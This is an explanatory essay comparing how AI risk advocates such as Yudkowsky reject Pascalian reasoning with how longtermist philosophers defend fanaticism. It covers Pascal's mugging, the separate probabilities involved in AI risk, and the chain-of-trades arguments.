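# AI Risk Advocates' Rejection of Pascalian Reasoning and Longtermists' Acceptance of Fanaticism

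## Pascal's mugging, fanaticism and the probabilities at issue

In Pascalian reasoning, a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines what to do. Critics of work on AI risk often say that the case for it is Pascalian because it multiplies a small chance of preventing human extinction by the number of people who might ever live, giving an expected value that far exceeds that of any other use of the money. Prominent advocates of the work disagree, saying that they would not act on such an argument either and that an AI catastrophe is far too likely for them to need one. Some academic philosophers, whose writing supports spending on the same cause, have argued, however, that it is right to act on tiny probabilities when the stakes are large enough.

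The best-known institution associated with the first position is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but it now calls for a halt to AI development. The second position developed around the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Philosophers there developed strong longtermism, the view that the best options in today's most important decisions are those with the best effects on the far future. Both institutes have close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

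Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are among the movement's largest donors. Their grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (2025), was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it reported making over $4 billion in grants on their behalf. It has funded AI safety since 2015 and has given money to both institutes. MIRI had received over $14.7 million from it by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants to GPI totaling about £2.4 million.

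### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs a dollar to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A player is equally likely to gain $2 or lose $1, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so playing is better according to expected value theory, which ranks options by their expected value.

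Few people object to that, least of all if they can play many times. The rule gets stranger when the bet comes once, at very long odds, for a very large prize. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, produced the first famous case in notes that he never finished. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing is the better bet. If God exists, the believer gains an infinitely happy eternity, and every other outcome is finite. Write p for the probability that God exists and f for the finite value of a believer's life if there is no God. The expected value of belief is then

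∞ × p + f × (1 − p),

which is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected value of disbelief is finite. The evidence for God hardly matters any more. One chance in a trillion does as well as one in two.

Some philosophers object to Pascal's wager because they doubt that infinite value makes sense. Others point out that there are many possible gods, including some who reward the followers of a rival religion or only atheists. Each of these gods has some positive probability and offers an infinite reward, so every policy has the same infinite expected value, and expected value gives no reason to choose one over another. One might reasonably hope that these problems come from the infinity, and that expected value reasoning would give sensible results if all the numbers were finite.

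### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The number is finite, but so large that it needs arrow notation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows, one fewer than in the threat, give a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers tall, which is already far beyond the number of atoms in the known universe.

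Yudkowsky argued that even if a threat becomes less probable as the number of victims rises, its probability need not fall fast enough to offset the larger number. He used Solomonoff induction, an idealised scheme in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A very short program can express a huge number. If adding one more arrow to the threat lengthens the program by ten bits, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out in ordinary digits. With enough arrows, the probability multiplied by the number of victims can be made arbitrarily large.

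Yudkowsky raised this as a problem about machines. A person laughs the mugger off, but an AI built to calculate expected value in this way would have no separate sense of the ridiculous with which to overrule its own sums. He did not conclude that anyone should pay. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and that he had no satisfactory account of what had gone wrong. (He has since refused to rest the case for AI work on such arguments.)

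The version that most philosophers cite is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and offers to bring him a much larger sum tomorrow if he hands over his wallet now. Pascal at first has a good reason to distrust larger promises. He gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing back ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance of bringing back 2,000 times as much, because he doubts that the man has the money. The mugger avoids this objection by claiming magical powers and asking how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, which fixes the probability before he hears the size of the promise. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy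 days. Multiplied by the probability, that comes to 100 expected happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Just before he does so, Pascal mentions some doubts about the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". This rules out the objection that worked against the wager, that when all the prizes are infinite, the expected values tie and give no reason to prefer any option. With finite prizes, the expected values tie only if the probabilities match exactly. The stranger might, for instance, kill his victims only if he *does* get the five dollars. But if his threat is even very slight evidence that he means it, that possibility does not fully cancel the one he threatens, and at these stakes any remaining difference outweighs everything else in the calculation.

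The story can also be told without magic. In Balfour's 2021 retelling, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub argues for a free pint by citing the size of humanity's possible future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it.

### Fanaticism and its denial

Pascal pays in the dialogue because he accepts a general principle, which philosophers call fanaticism. The word is a technical term in this literature and no insult; people who hold the view use it of themselves. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, traces the usage to Nick Bostrom's work on infinite ethics and to Nicholas Beckstead's doctoral thesis, though Beckstead's own word for the nearest idea was "recklessness". Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments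 for Fanaticism*, has a compact notation for it. Let p∗N stand for a gamble that yields N happy lives with probability p and none otherwise, and let ≻ mean "is better than". Fanaticism is then the claim that

for every n and every p > 0, there is an N such that p∗N ≻ 1∗n.

Anti-fanaticism is the denial of this. There is some sure good n and some probability p so small that no finite N, however large, makes the gamble better. (The word has a narrower use too. For Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, an anti-fanatic holds that reason requires preferring the sure thing in such cases, which leaves room for a middle view on which reason requires neither preference.)

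Expected value theory leads to fanaticism in one step if there is no ceiling on how good an outcome can be. The gamble p∗N has an expected value of p × N lives, so it beats saving n lives for certain whenever N is greater than n/p. One well-known way to block this step is to cap the value of any outcome at some amount B. A gamble with probability p is then never worth more than p × B, so for small enough p the sure good is better. Another well-known way is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Both have drawbacks, and Wilkinson argues that these are worse than fanaticism itself, even for someone who rejects expected value theory. Russell, another philosopher who published through GPI, found neither of the arguments he examined persuasive and left the question open.

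Wilkinson's own example is closer to a donor's choice than the mugging in the alley is. A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The second does speculative research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that this donation, and no other, leads to endless numbers of blissful lives. Wilkinson lets the chance be as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰. He admits that choosing the second charity strikes him as intuitively wrong, but he defends the choice anyway.

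### Three probabilities

The positronium case involves only one probability, the chance that the donation works. Arguments about AI risk involve at least three, and people conflate them.

- The chance of catastrophe, often called p(doom), is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
- The programme's chance is the probability that a whole line of work, such as all AI safety research, averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.
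- The marginal chance is the probability that one more person, grant or dollar makes that difference.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the chance of catastrophe without any safety research is 10%. A $10 billion research programme would avert the catastrophe in one of every ten cases where it would otherwise occur. The programme therefore has a 1% chance of averting catastrophe, and it lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. If the money is divided into ten million grants of $1,000 that all contribute equally, the marginal chance for each grant is 1% divided by ten million, or one in a billion.

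So a donor can believe that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and also be 99.9999999% sure that a $1,000 grant will change nothing. The probability of making a difference depends heavily on the amount of money considered. In the same example, a $10 million grant has one chance in 100,000 of making the difference, and the whole $10 billion has a 1% chance. About eight billion people are alive today, and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is worth eight lives in expectation. The $1,000 grant would therefore have a respectable expected value even if future generations counted for nothing, although it would be very unlikely to succeed.

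*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley 2026) argues that, of the three probabilities, the chance that an action will make a difference decides whether an argument is Pascalian. In its example, God will toss a coin at the end of time, and everyone will go to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. His reply fails because you doubt that giving him your wallet will affect the coin. That seems right, and it means that a high chance of catastrophe cannot by itself answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning. Thornley does not think that AI safety work is in fact a mugging, because the people who will decide how AI goes are few and can be reached. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*,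 people sometimes make the opposite mistake of applying the label to any case with very high stakes, whatever the probability.

Tarsney argues that a high chance of catastrophe makes less difference than one might think. In his view, work on existential risk is like voting for a candidate who already has a middling chance of winning, because it slightly changes that chance. Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 1 and a two-in-a-billion chance of winning a billion. The gamble has the higher expected value, 2 against 1, but to many people it looks fanatical. Now suppose that the prize of a billion is already about as likely as not, and the choice is between a sure gain of 1 and raising the probability of the prize by two in a billion. No outcome in this second case is improbable, yet the gamble is ahead by the same margin as before. Tarsney expects that anyone who balks at the first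 gamble will balk at the second. If so, anti-fanaticism has to cover small *changes* in probability, or it will not apply to most real decisions.

None of this settles which probabilities are too small to act on. The probability in Bostrom's mugging is one in 10 quadrillion, ten million times smaller than the one in a billion in the hypothetical grant. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that people routinely insure or take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, and nobody considers this Pascalian. An advocate can consistently refuse Bostrom's mugger and fund AI safety, provided they are willing to set a threshold and the chance that their funding makes a difference is above it.

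Do the advocates who refuse to act on tiny probabilities really disagree with the longtermists who accept fanaticism, or do the two groups have different probabilities in mind? Do funders allocate money for AI risk according to their stated principles?

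## AI risk advocates who reject arguments from tiny probabilities

Most of what AI risk advocates say against Pascalian reasoning goes back to Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" and has often objected to the way people use it. He wrote the main texts between 2009 and 2013, many of them on LessWrong, a discussion forum he founded.

### Low odds, not high stakes

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) recounts saying that if physics allows humanity an infinite future, losing that future would outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky answered that the wager fails because the Christian God is extremely improbable and because equally improbable gods offer the opposite payoff for the same act, not because the payoff is large. Another argument can have an enormous payoff without either fault.

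His main example is cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Critics notice that the payoff is large and infer that the argument would hold even if the probability were tiny. They then somehow conclude that the probability *is* tiny and stop thinking about it. But whether cryonics could work depends on how brains store memories and whether the companies survive, and the size of the payoff is no evidence about either. Likewise, nobody can work out how likely an AI catastrophe is from how bad it would be.

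Some readers thought the huge payoff was more of a problem than this allowed. One commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, which reopened the post for discussion in 2013, argued that rival gods do not cancel exactly. The existence of Christianity is slight evidence for the Christian God, so some god is favored over the others, and the huge payoff then outweighs the tiny probability. The same reply defeats the cancellation argument in Pascal's mugging, and it seems correct. The commenter still accepted the post's practical point that a low but not tiny chance of a large payoff deserves attention.

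Yudkowsky repeated his point in a 2013 comment that opens with the same line three times in capitals: *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. A critic replied that Pascal had started from even odds that God exists. Yudkowsky answered that the wager would make far more sense at even odds, and that people regard it as a fallacy because Pascal or later defenders went on to claim that it also works at much lower odds.

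The critic had a better objection, which he called a "Pascal Scam". A swindler announces a 50% chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless he gets a lot of money. His listeners think the probability is much lower, but they pay anyway because so many lives are at stake. Whether the reasoning is Pascalian therefore depends on the probability the payer believes. An advocate who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of catastrophe is not reasoning in a Pascalian way, but a donor who thinks the advocate is almost certainly wrong, and gives only because the stakes are so high, may well be.

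### Fermi's ten per cent

The fullest statement of the position, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky 2013), came in the same year. It begins by rejecting the wager on practical grounds. Yudkowsky writes that people who build their lives around an enormous prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 are "almost certainly doomed in practice", and that clever reasoning of this kind never pays off unless they have also underestimated the chance. One commenter jokingly agreed that they would be doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. The joke is fair, because a fanatic knows that the gamble will almost certainly fail and thinks it worth taking anyway, so the likelihood of failure can't be the whole objection.

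Most of the essay is about the exception, where someone has set the chance too low. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, so he had a more prestigious friend, Isidor Rabi, speak to him. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which might then split more uranium. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

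Yudkowsky thinks Fermi should have given a higher probability that chain reactions were possible, as they turned out to be. He can find no physical reason to have put the chance as low as 10%. In his view, chain reactions were the default projection from what physicists already knew, and ruling them out would have required some new fact. He therefore doesn't treat the story as a success for multiplying a low probability by a large impact, although it looks like one.

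Yudkowsky also suspects that Fermi made the number up. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he could have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, or any number low enough to avoid the objection. A rule of multiplying small probabilities by large impacts doesn't help against a sceptic who can name a smaller probability. In 2015, the Global Priorities Project, an effective altruist research group, published an online calculator for estimating how much AI risk matters. Its menu for the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century ran from 90% down to 0.01%. People similarly complained that they could not choose one in a million or one in a billion.

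The history supports Yudkowsky less than he suggests. As commenters pointed out, a chain reaction needs each fission to release enough spare neutrons, and nobody had yet measured whether it did. Rhodes quotes Herbert Anderson, Fermi's partner in the experiments, as saying that nothing known at the time guaranteed it. Another reason for doubt was that uranium in the ground does not explode. Fermi's 10% may still have been too low, but he had grounds for it beyond a wish to seem sceptical.

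The essay's title refers to two mistakes that can partly cancel each other out. The first is using clever arguments to push the probability of something important far below what the evidence suggests. The second is multiplying that tiny probability by an enormous payoff and acting on the result. People who make both mistakes may at least end up working on the right problem. Yudkowsky thinks it is worse to correct only the second mistake, because people who do so will ignore real dangers.

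He lists several ways of pushing a probability down:

- Someone can list all the things that must go right in a row, without listing the alternative routes to the same result.
- Someone can class Szilard among people who think the fate of the world depends on them, most of whom are wrong.
- Someone can complain that there is no experimental proof, at a stage when there would be none even if the idea were true.

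A discussion of cryonics under the essay shows the effect of listing many conditions. One reader multiplied the probabilities of four conditions (95%, 80%, 30% and 20%) and got just under 5%. Another reader immediately added a fifth condition, that the person has to die in a way that allows good preservation. Someone else then complained that nobody ever lists the extra ways things could go right, such as a new company taking over the frozen patients from a failed one.

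Yudkowsky instead proposes taking the evidence at face value, without lowering a probability because the claim sounds absurd. He adds that people who do this shouldn't panic at every 0.01% chance of something big, because they will encounter dozens of them, and panicking at each would leave no attention for a danger whose face-value probability is large.

Yudkowsky considers one more way to justify Szilard's work. Szilard could have told himself that he was probably a crackpot, assigned a tiny chance to being right, multiplied it by the stakes and carried on. If everyone in his position did that, the worlds in real trouble would still get help. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that people work this way. He thinks someone who truly believed that chain reactions had only a tiny chance of mattering would leave to invent better refrigerators, and anyone who kept working on chain reactions would not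 really believe the tiny number. He does not want people with such divided beliefs handling nuclear weapons.

### The disavowal and its exception for small contributions

Towards the end of the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky writes of existential risk, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning." He argues that several technologies could decide humanity's future, including engineered biology, brain-computer interfaces and AI. If one has only a tiny chance of mattering, he reasons, another should have a larger chance of mattering just as much, and people should work on that one.

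A reader asked about a case in which MIRI reduces existential risk by a respectable amount, but a $100 donation raises its chance of success only very slightly. Would it be wrong to donate on the grounds that a very slight chance of saving the world is worth more than $100? Yudkowsky said no, and explained in a note at the end of the essay that his rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts applies to "large-scale projects and lines of historical probability". Each added dollar raises the chance of success only slightly for any big effort that either succeeds or fails, and he sees nothing Pascalian in that. He would call it Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether to spend the next dollar elsewhere.

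Yudkowsky's test applies to the whole programme's chance of success, and he sets no lower limit on the marginal chance. The $1,000 grant in the earlier example passes despite its one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference, because the programme's 1% chance is not tiny. Thornley's test applies to the chance that the particular action makes a difference, so the two tests can give different results for the same donation.

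Yudkowsky applied the test to a real calculation in a reply under his comment in capitals. The calculation came from a recorded talk, mainly about how to estimate the value of information. It multiplied an 80% chance that AI arrives eventually, an 80% chance that it kills everyone if nobody builds in safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they do, which gives a little over 7%. Yudkowsky thought several of the figures were too low, but he said that sane people start internet companies for a 7% chance of a large payoff. His critic objected to the 30% figure. The critic argued that, for the calculation to apply to a donor, there would have to be a 30% chance that humanity lives if MIRI gets its funding and dies if it doesn't, and could not see how any donor could be so confident. Yudkowsky considered it false modesty to give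 the problem a large probability of mattering but MIRI only a tiny probability of helping to solve it.

### Comparative and absolute rejection

Someone may reject a long shot because there is a more likely way to get the same prize, which is a comparative rejection. Someone may also reject it because the probability is too small for any prize to make up for. This is an absolute rejection, and it is the only one of the two that counts as anti-fanaticism.

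A fanatic can consistently reject a long shot when a likelier project is available. If a good long-term future has value V, a project that raises its probability by one in a thousand has an expected value of V/1,000, and one that raises it by one in a million has an expected value of V/1,000,000. If the projects cost the same, the likelier one is a thousand times better however large V is. Ordinary expected value theory gives this result without a cap on value or a threshold for probabilities. To find out whether someone rejects fanaticism, one has to ask whether they would give up a smaller, certain good for the long shot if the likelier project weren't available.

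Yudkowsky's most definite threshold depends on how AI compares with other risks. In the online discussion of Baez's *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (2011), the last part of a long interview with him, Yudkowsky told the novelist Greg Egan that the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity was easily above 10%. If someone could show that it was under 1%, he said, then AI was probably the wrong place for the next dollar, because other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, would be more important. He explicitly excluded global warming from these. He would drop AI only until people had dealt with everything more realistic, whereas someone with an absolute threshold would have no reason to come back to it.

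Two years later he gave his reasons in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had said that many readers of the forum seemed to accept arguments like the mugger's as grounds for giving to a charity. Yudkowsky asked who these people were, since he had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" to illustrate a fallacy. He wrote that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities, because there are ways to reduce the risk that have at least a medium probability of working, and these rule out the improbable ones if money can move between them. He admitted that it sometimes can't, as when someone who gives to asteroid defence has no interest in AI.

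His other reason was that people who argue that the probability can be as small as you like make themselves insensitive to reality. If an argument works equally well at one in ten and one in a trillion, nothing anyone discovers about AI will change its conclusion. People who argue this way can also avoid debating the evidence, which Yudkowsky considers rude. A fanatic could meet these objections by giving an honest estimate and defending it, because they concern how to argue and not what to do when the honest estimate is one in a trillion.

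Yudkowsky had been giving similar advice since MIRI was called the Singularity Institute. In an older comment, which a reply identifies as his, he said he kept telling people at the institute never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing". He thought this sounded like an attempt to end the debate, and like something people say when their case is weak. He wanted them to dispute the low estimate instead, and he put the probability at no less than 5%. Since he had to keep repeating the advice, some people at the institute were probably making the argument.

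Yudkowsky comes nearest to an absolute rejection in his reply about the recorded talk. His critic had said that the talk gave a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. Before checking, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it claimed nothing better, because he doesn't take on long-term projects at such poor odds, though he added that an equally small danger is sometimes enough to put him off doing something. Taken alone, this is a flat refusal to act on odds five hundred times better than one in a million. But he also said that there ought to be at least one effort against existential risk with better odds, and that if there isn't, "you ought to make one". He said that people who can't start one should fund somebody starting a project whose chances are not known to be so poor. In the same paragraph he wrote that existential risk dominates the rest of philanthropy because the value of future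 galaxies "stomps everything else", which would be surprising if he thought tiny probabilities of huge prizes were worthless.

A reply under the 2013 essay, apparently by Yudkowsky, gives a similar figure. He is usually fine with dropping "a one-time probability of 0.1%" from his calculations, and would be uncomfortable building his life around even a 10% chance. He would still scream pretty loudly about an asteroid that had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity if nobody was doing anything about it. He gives no comparative reason for dropping the 0.1% probability, so this could be an absolute rejection, though "usually" suggests a rule of thumb for a person with limited attention. Another commenter in the thread would not call it Pascalian to worry if humanity's whole future depended on a particular person not winning the lottery, because lottery odds are well defined. That commenter thought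 the term should apply only to probabilities too small for anyone to state meaningfully.

In the sentence after the disavowal in the essay, Yudkowsky writes that you "cannot justifiably trade off tiny probabilities of x-risk [existential risk] improvement" against work that does nothing to bring about "a happy intergalactic civilization", but that there is no need to keep track of tiny probabilities when medium-sized ones are available. The more natural reading is that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outranks any amount of ordinary good, though the opening words could also be taken as a ban on using tiny probabilities to justify neglecting ordinary good works. The word "but" makes sense only on the first reading, where he concedes something to the fanatic and then explains why the concession makes no practical difference. The remark about an intergalactic civilization also supports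 that reading.

If that is what he meant, Yudkowsky's stated view in 2013 was very close to fanaticism, but not quite the same. Fanaticism covers every probability above zero, while he was talking about one outcome, the future that humanity could actually have. A person can believe that a one-in-a-million chance of that future is worth more than a hospital without believing the same about a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance.

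In the version philosophers usually cite, even Yudkowsky's refusal to pay the mugger doesn't require him to reject fanaticism. He complained in 2013 that Bostrom had made the mugger's offer far too small. Bostrom's mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days, and Yudkowsky said he would give less than one chance in 10¹⁸ that a random stranger has the necessary powers. The offer is then worth less than one expected happy day, while the wallet is worth one, so multiplying value by probability already favors keeping the wallet. The original problem arises only for numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3, where the prize grows far faster than its probability can shrink. He thought prizes no larger than the known universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, should not cause this problem, because people alive today should have many medium-sized chances of affecting what happens to it.

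No leading advocate seems to have said explicitly that they would ignore a one-in-a-million risk of extinction even if they had no better way to protect the future. In their well-known statements, they either argue that something likelier deserves the effort or give a personal rule of thumb. Yudkowsky may not want an absolute threshold, because he tests any rule about high-impact scenarios by asking whether it would "screw over the planet" if such a scenario turned out to be real. A rule to ignore everything below one in a million would fail that test on a planet whose only hope was a one-in-two-million chance.

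### When survival is the long shot

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post that gave humanity almost no chance of surviving AI. Until then, the usual complaint had been that the chance of catastrophe was tiny, but the post made the chance of preventing it look tiny instead. A programme to prevent catastrophe cannot be more likely to succeed than humanity is to survive, so someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe must think that every such programme will probably fail. By the test in Yudkowsky's 2013 note, work on AI could therefore become Pascalian because catastrophe was so likely.

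One reader asked whether people should turn to other threats that they had a real chance of stopping. An advocate can reply that if AI will almost certainly kill everyone, preventing a pandemic also hardly raises the probability of a good long-term future, because AI would still have to go well afterwards.

A reply from that April, apparently by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, distinguishes more clearly than Yudkowsky had between odds that are worse than the alternatives and odds that are too small in absolute terms. The writer first makes the comparative point that, if the aim is to make the universe as a whole go well, it would be silly to focus on ideas with a one-in-a-million chance of vastly improving the future when others have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The writer then considers someone who wonders whether to give up on the future and spend a few years playing sudoku and watching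 Netflix before AI kills them. This person has no likelier way to secure a good future, but the writer still thinks that some odds are too small to act on. In the writer's view, hard work would obviously not be worth doing if it raised humanity's chance of survival from one in 10^(10^100) to five in 10^(10^100), but a chance of one in 100 would be far too high to justify giving up.

This is the clearest case of an absolute rejection from someone close to MIRI, but the odds are so extreme that a fanatic could agree with it too. Even if a good future contained one happy life for every atom in the known universe, or 10⁸⁰ lives, four chances in 10^(10^100) of getting it would be worth much less than a trillionth of one life, so an expected value calculation also favours the sudoku. The fanatic would only add that some much larger prize would justify the work at the same odds. The writer calls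 the example "anti-Pascalian reasoning", which suggests they think the probability alone is enough to reject the work, but the example doesn't prove it. It also doesn't settle which probabilities between one in 100 and one in 10^(10^100) are too small to act on.

Less prominent people have named a cut-off inside that range. One of the critics in the 2022 discussion proposed giving less weight to events so unlikely that one would expect nothing as extreme to happen even once in human history. For something on the scale of making AI safe, the critic put this threshold at about one in 1,000, and would drop the objection if the chance of success was over 1%. An alignment researcher, commenting on Yudkowsky's pessimism, wrote that they would never accept something like a year of torture to raise the probability of a good future by an astronomically small amount. If they had shared Yudkowsky's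 apparent beliefs about the odds, the researcher might have given up the work altogether. Both objections are about the value of a tiny chance, and would apply even if no better option were available.

### The same defence in newer statements

Advocates now mostly defend themselves by denying that the probability is small. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AISafety.info's page for newcomers, *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, gives the standard reply that people worried about AI generally think disaster "quite plausible, and maybe even probable". According to a footnote, a Pascalian argument might be the only way left to justify caring if there were a good reason to think catastrophe extremely improbable. Critics should then argue that such a reason exists, without bringing up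 Pascal. This is good advice about what to dispute, but it leaves open whether the site's writers would accept the Pascalian argument if they needed it.

For an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruism movement, asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a number like one in a sextillion and then appealed to the size of the future. These answers are poor evidence about the risk itself, because people who think it negligible tend not to take such jobs, and Brennan, whose own guess is about 1%, also mentions groupthink. But they do suggest that people who work in AI safety are not motivated by what they consider a remote possibility.

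Brennan rejects Pascalian reasoning about the far future, and accuses some "very silly people" of using it. Brennan argues that people can handle chances of one in 100 and perhaps one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves below about one in a billion. At one in a sextillion, they would also have to consider that their main effect on the world might be to delay a stranger on the way home, and so change which child the stranger conceives. Brennan also cites the optimiser's curse, which is that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value tend to pick one they have overestimated. The rougher the estimates, the larger the expected disappointment. These are reasons to distrust tiny probabilities that people have made up, but they don't count against fanaticism as philosophers define it, because that definition takes the probability as given.

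Daniel Speyer's speech *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* makes the strongest claim about what advocates have said, that no major AI safety advocate has ever called AI worth preparing for however unlikely it is. That may be true of the main arguments prominent people have published. But Yudkowsky's sentence about tiny improvements in existential risk is close to an exception, and his repeated warnings to colleagues suggest that less prominent advocates did say such things. Speyer also takes some small probabilities seriously. He puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million and still recommends a seatbelt. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* treats one-in-a-million risks the same way. Both accept far longer odds than the 1 in 2,000 that Yudkowsky rejected, so the advocates who reject Pascalian reasoning do not agree on what they are rejecting.

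A reader of Brennan's post objected that it addresses the wrong criticism. The reader argued that critics who bring up Pascal are attacking the claim that tiny changes in existential risk outweigh everything else. On this view, that claim depends on septillions of people living in the future, which is improbable and becomes less likely as the chance of extinction rises. The reader is right that a 10% chance of extinction does not show that septillions of people will otherwise exist. However, a high chance of extinction only modestly reduces the probability of a vast future. Even a 99% chance leaves a 1% chance of survival, which makes a vast future at most a hundred times less likely than it would be if survival were certain.

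## The philosophical arguments for accepting fanaticism

Most philosophers who argue for fanaticism admit that it sounds absurd. They take it seriously because every way of rejecting it seems to have worse implications. The simplest argument, which goes back to Beckstead's doctoral thesis, is a series of trades that each seem worth making.

Suppose you can save one life for certain. Someone offers to cut your chance of success by 1% and multiply the number of lives by ten, which gives you a 99% chance of saving ten people. That looks like a clear improvement. If you keep accepting the same offer, after k trades you have a 0.99ᵏ chance of saving 10ᵏ lives.

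| Trades accepted | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 69 | just under 50% | 10⁶⁹ |
| 459 | just under 1% | 10⁴⁵⁹ |
| 1,375 | just under one in a million | 10¹³⁷⁵ |

The argument needs two premises. Every trade must be an improvement, and "better than" must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. The same reasoning works starting from a billion lives saved for certain, and the trades can continue. After 22,911 trades the chance of success is below one in 10¹⁰⁰, and preferring that gamble to the certainty is fanaticism. The argument doesn't rely on expected value. Each trade multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 9.9, but someone could accept the trades just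 because they look good, without any rule for multiplying probabilities by payoffs.

With tenfold increases, the prize soon becomes unrealistically large. After 80 trades, you have a 45% chance of saving one life for every atom in the known universe. Smaller increases avoid this. If the prize grows by only 14% at each trade, it reaches about 10⁷⁸ lives when the chance falls below one in a million. It is less obvious that 14% more lives is always worth a 1% cut in the chance, but many people would take that trade too.

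Someone who denies transitivity can accept every trade and still prefer the sure life to the last gamble. But if they would pay a penny for each swap they consider an improvement, a trader can lead them through all 1,375 trades and then swap the last gamble back for the original life, leaving them where they started but 1,376 pennies poorer. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, reject transitivity. Wilkinson replies that the most compelling arguments for doing so depend on there being several kinds of value, whereas lives are the only kind of value in the chain.

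The alternative is to reject one of the trades, which means that at some point between certainty and one in a million, no prize, however large, makes up for a 1% cut in the chance of winning. Nobody has to know where that point is, and it may be vague. Making the cuts smaller doesn't remove it, because a longer chain of smaller cuts still reaches one in a million. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will think this a minor drawback of avoiding fanaticism, and he relies more on other arguments.

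### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a more general version of the chain. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with ten times as many years but a 0.1% lower chance of working, and then repeats the offer. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and, as expected, it doesn't work.

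They prove that every theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three features:

- It is reckless, which is almost the same as being fanatical.
- It is timid, meaning that in some cases a slight fall in the probability of a prize outweighs any finite increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
- It is non-transitive.

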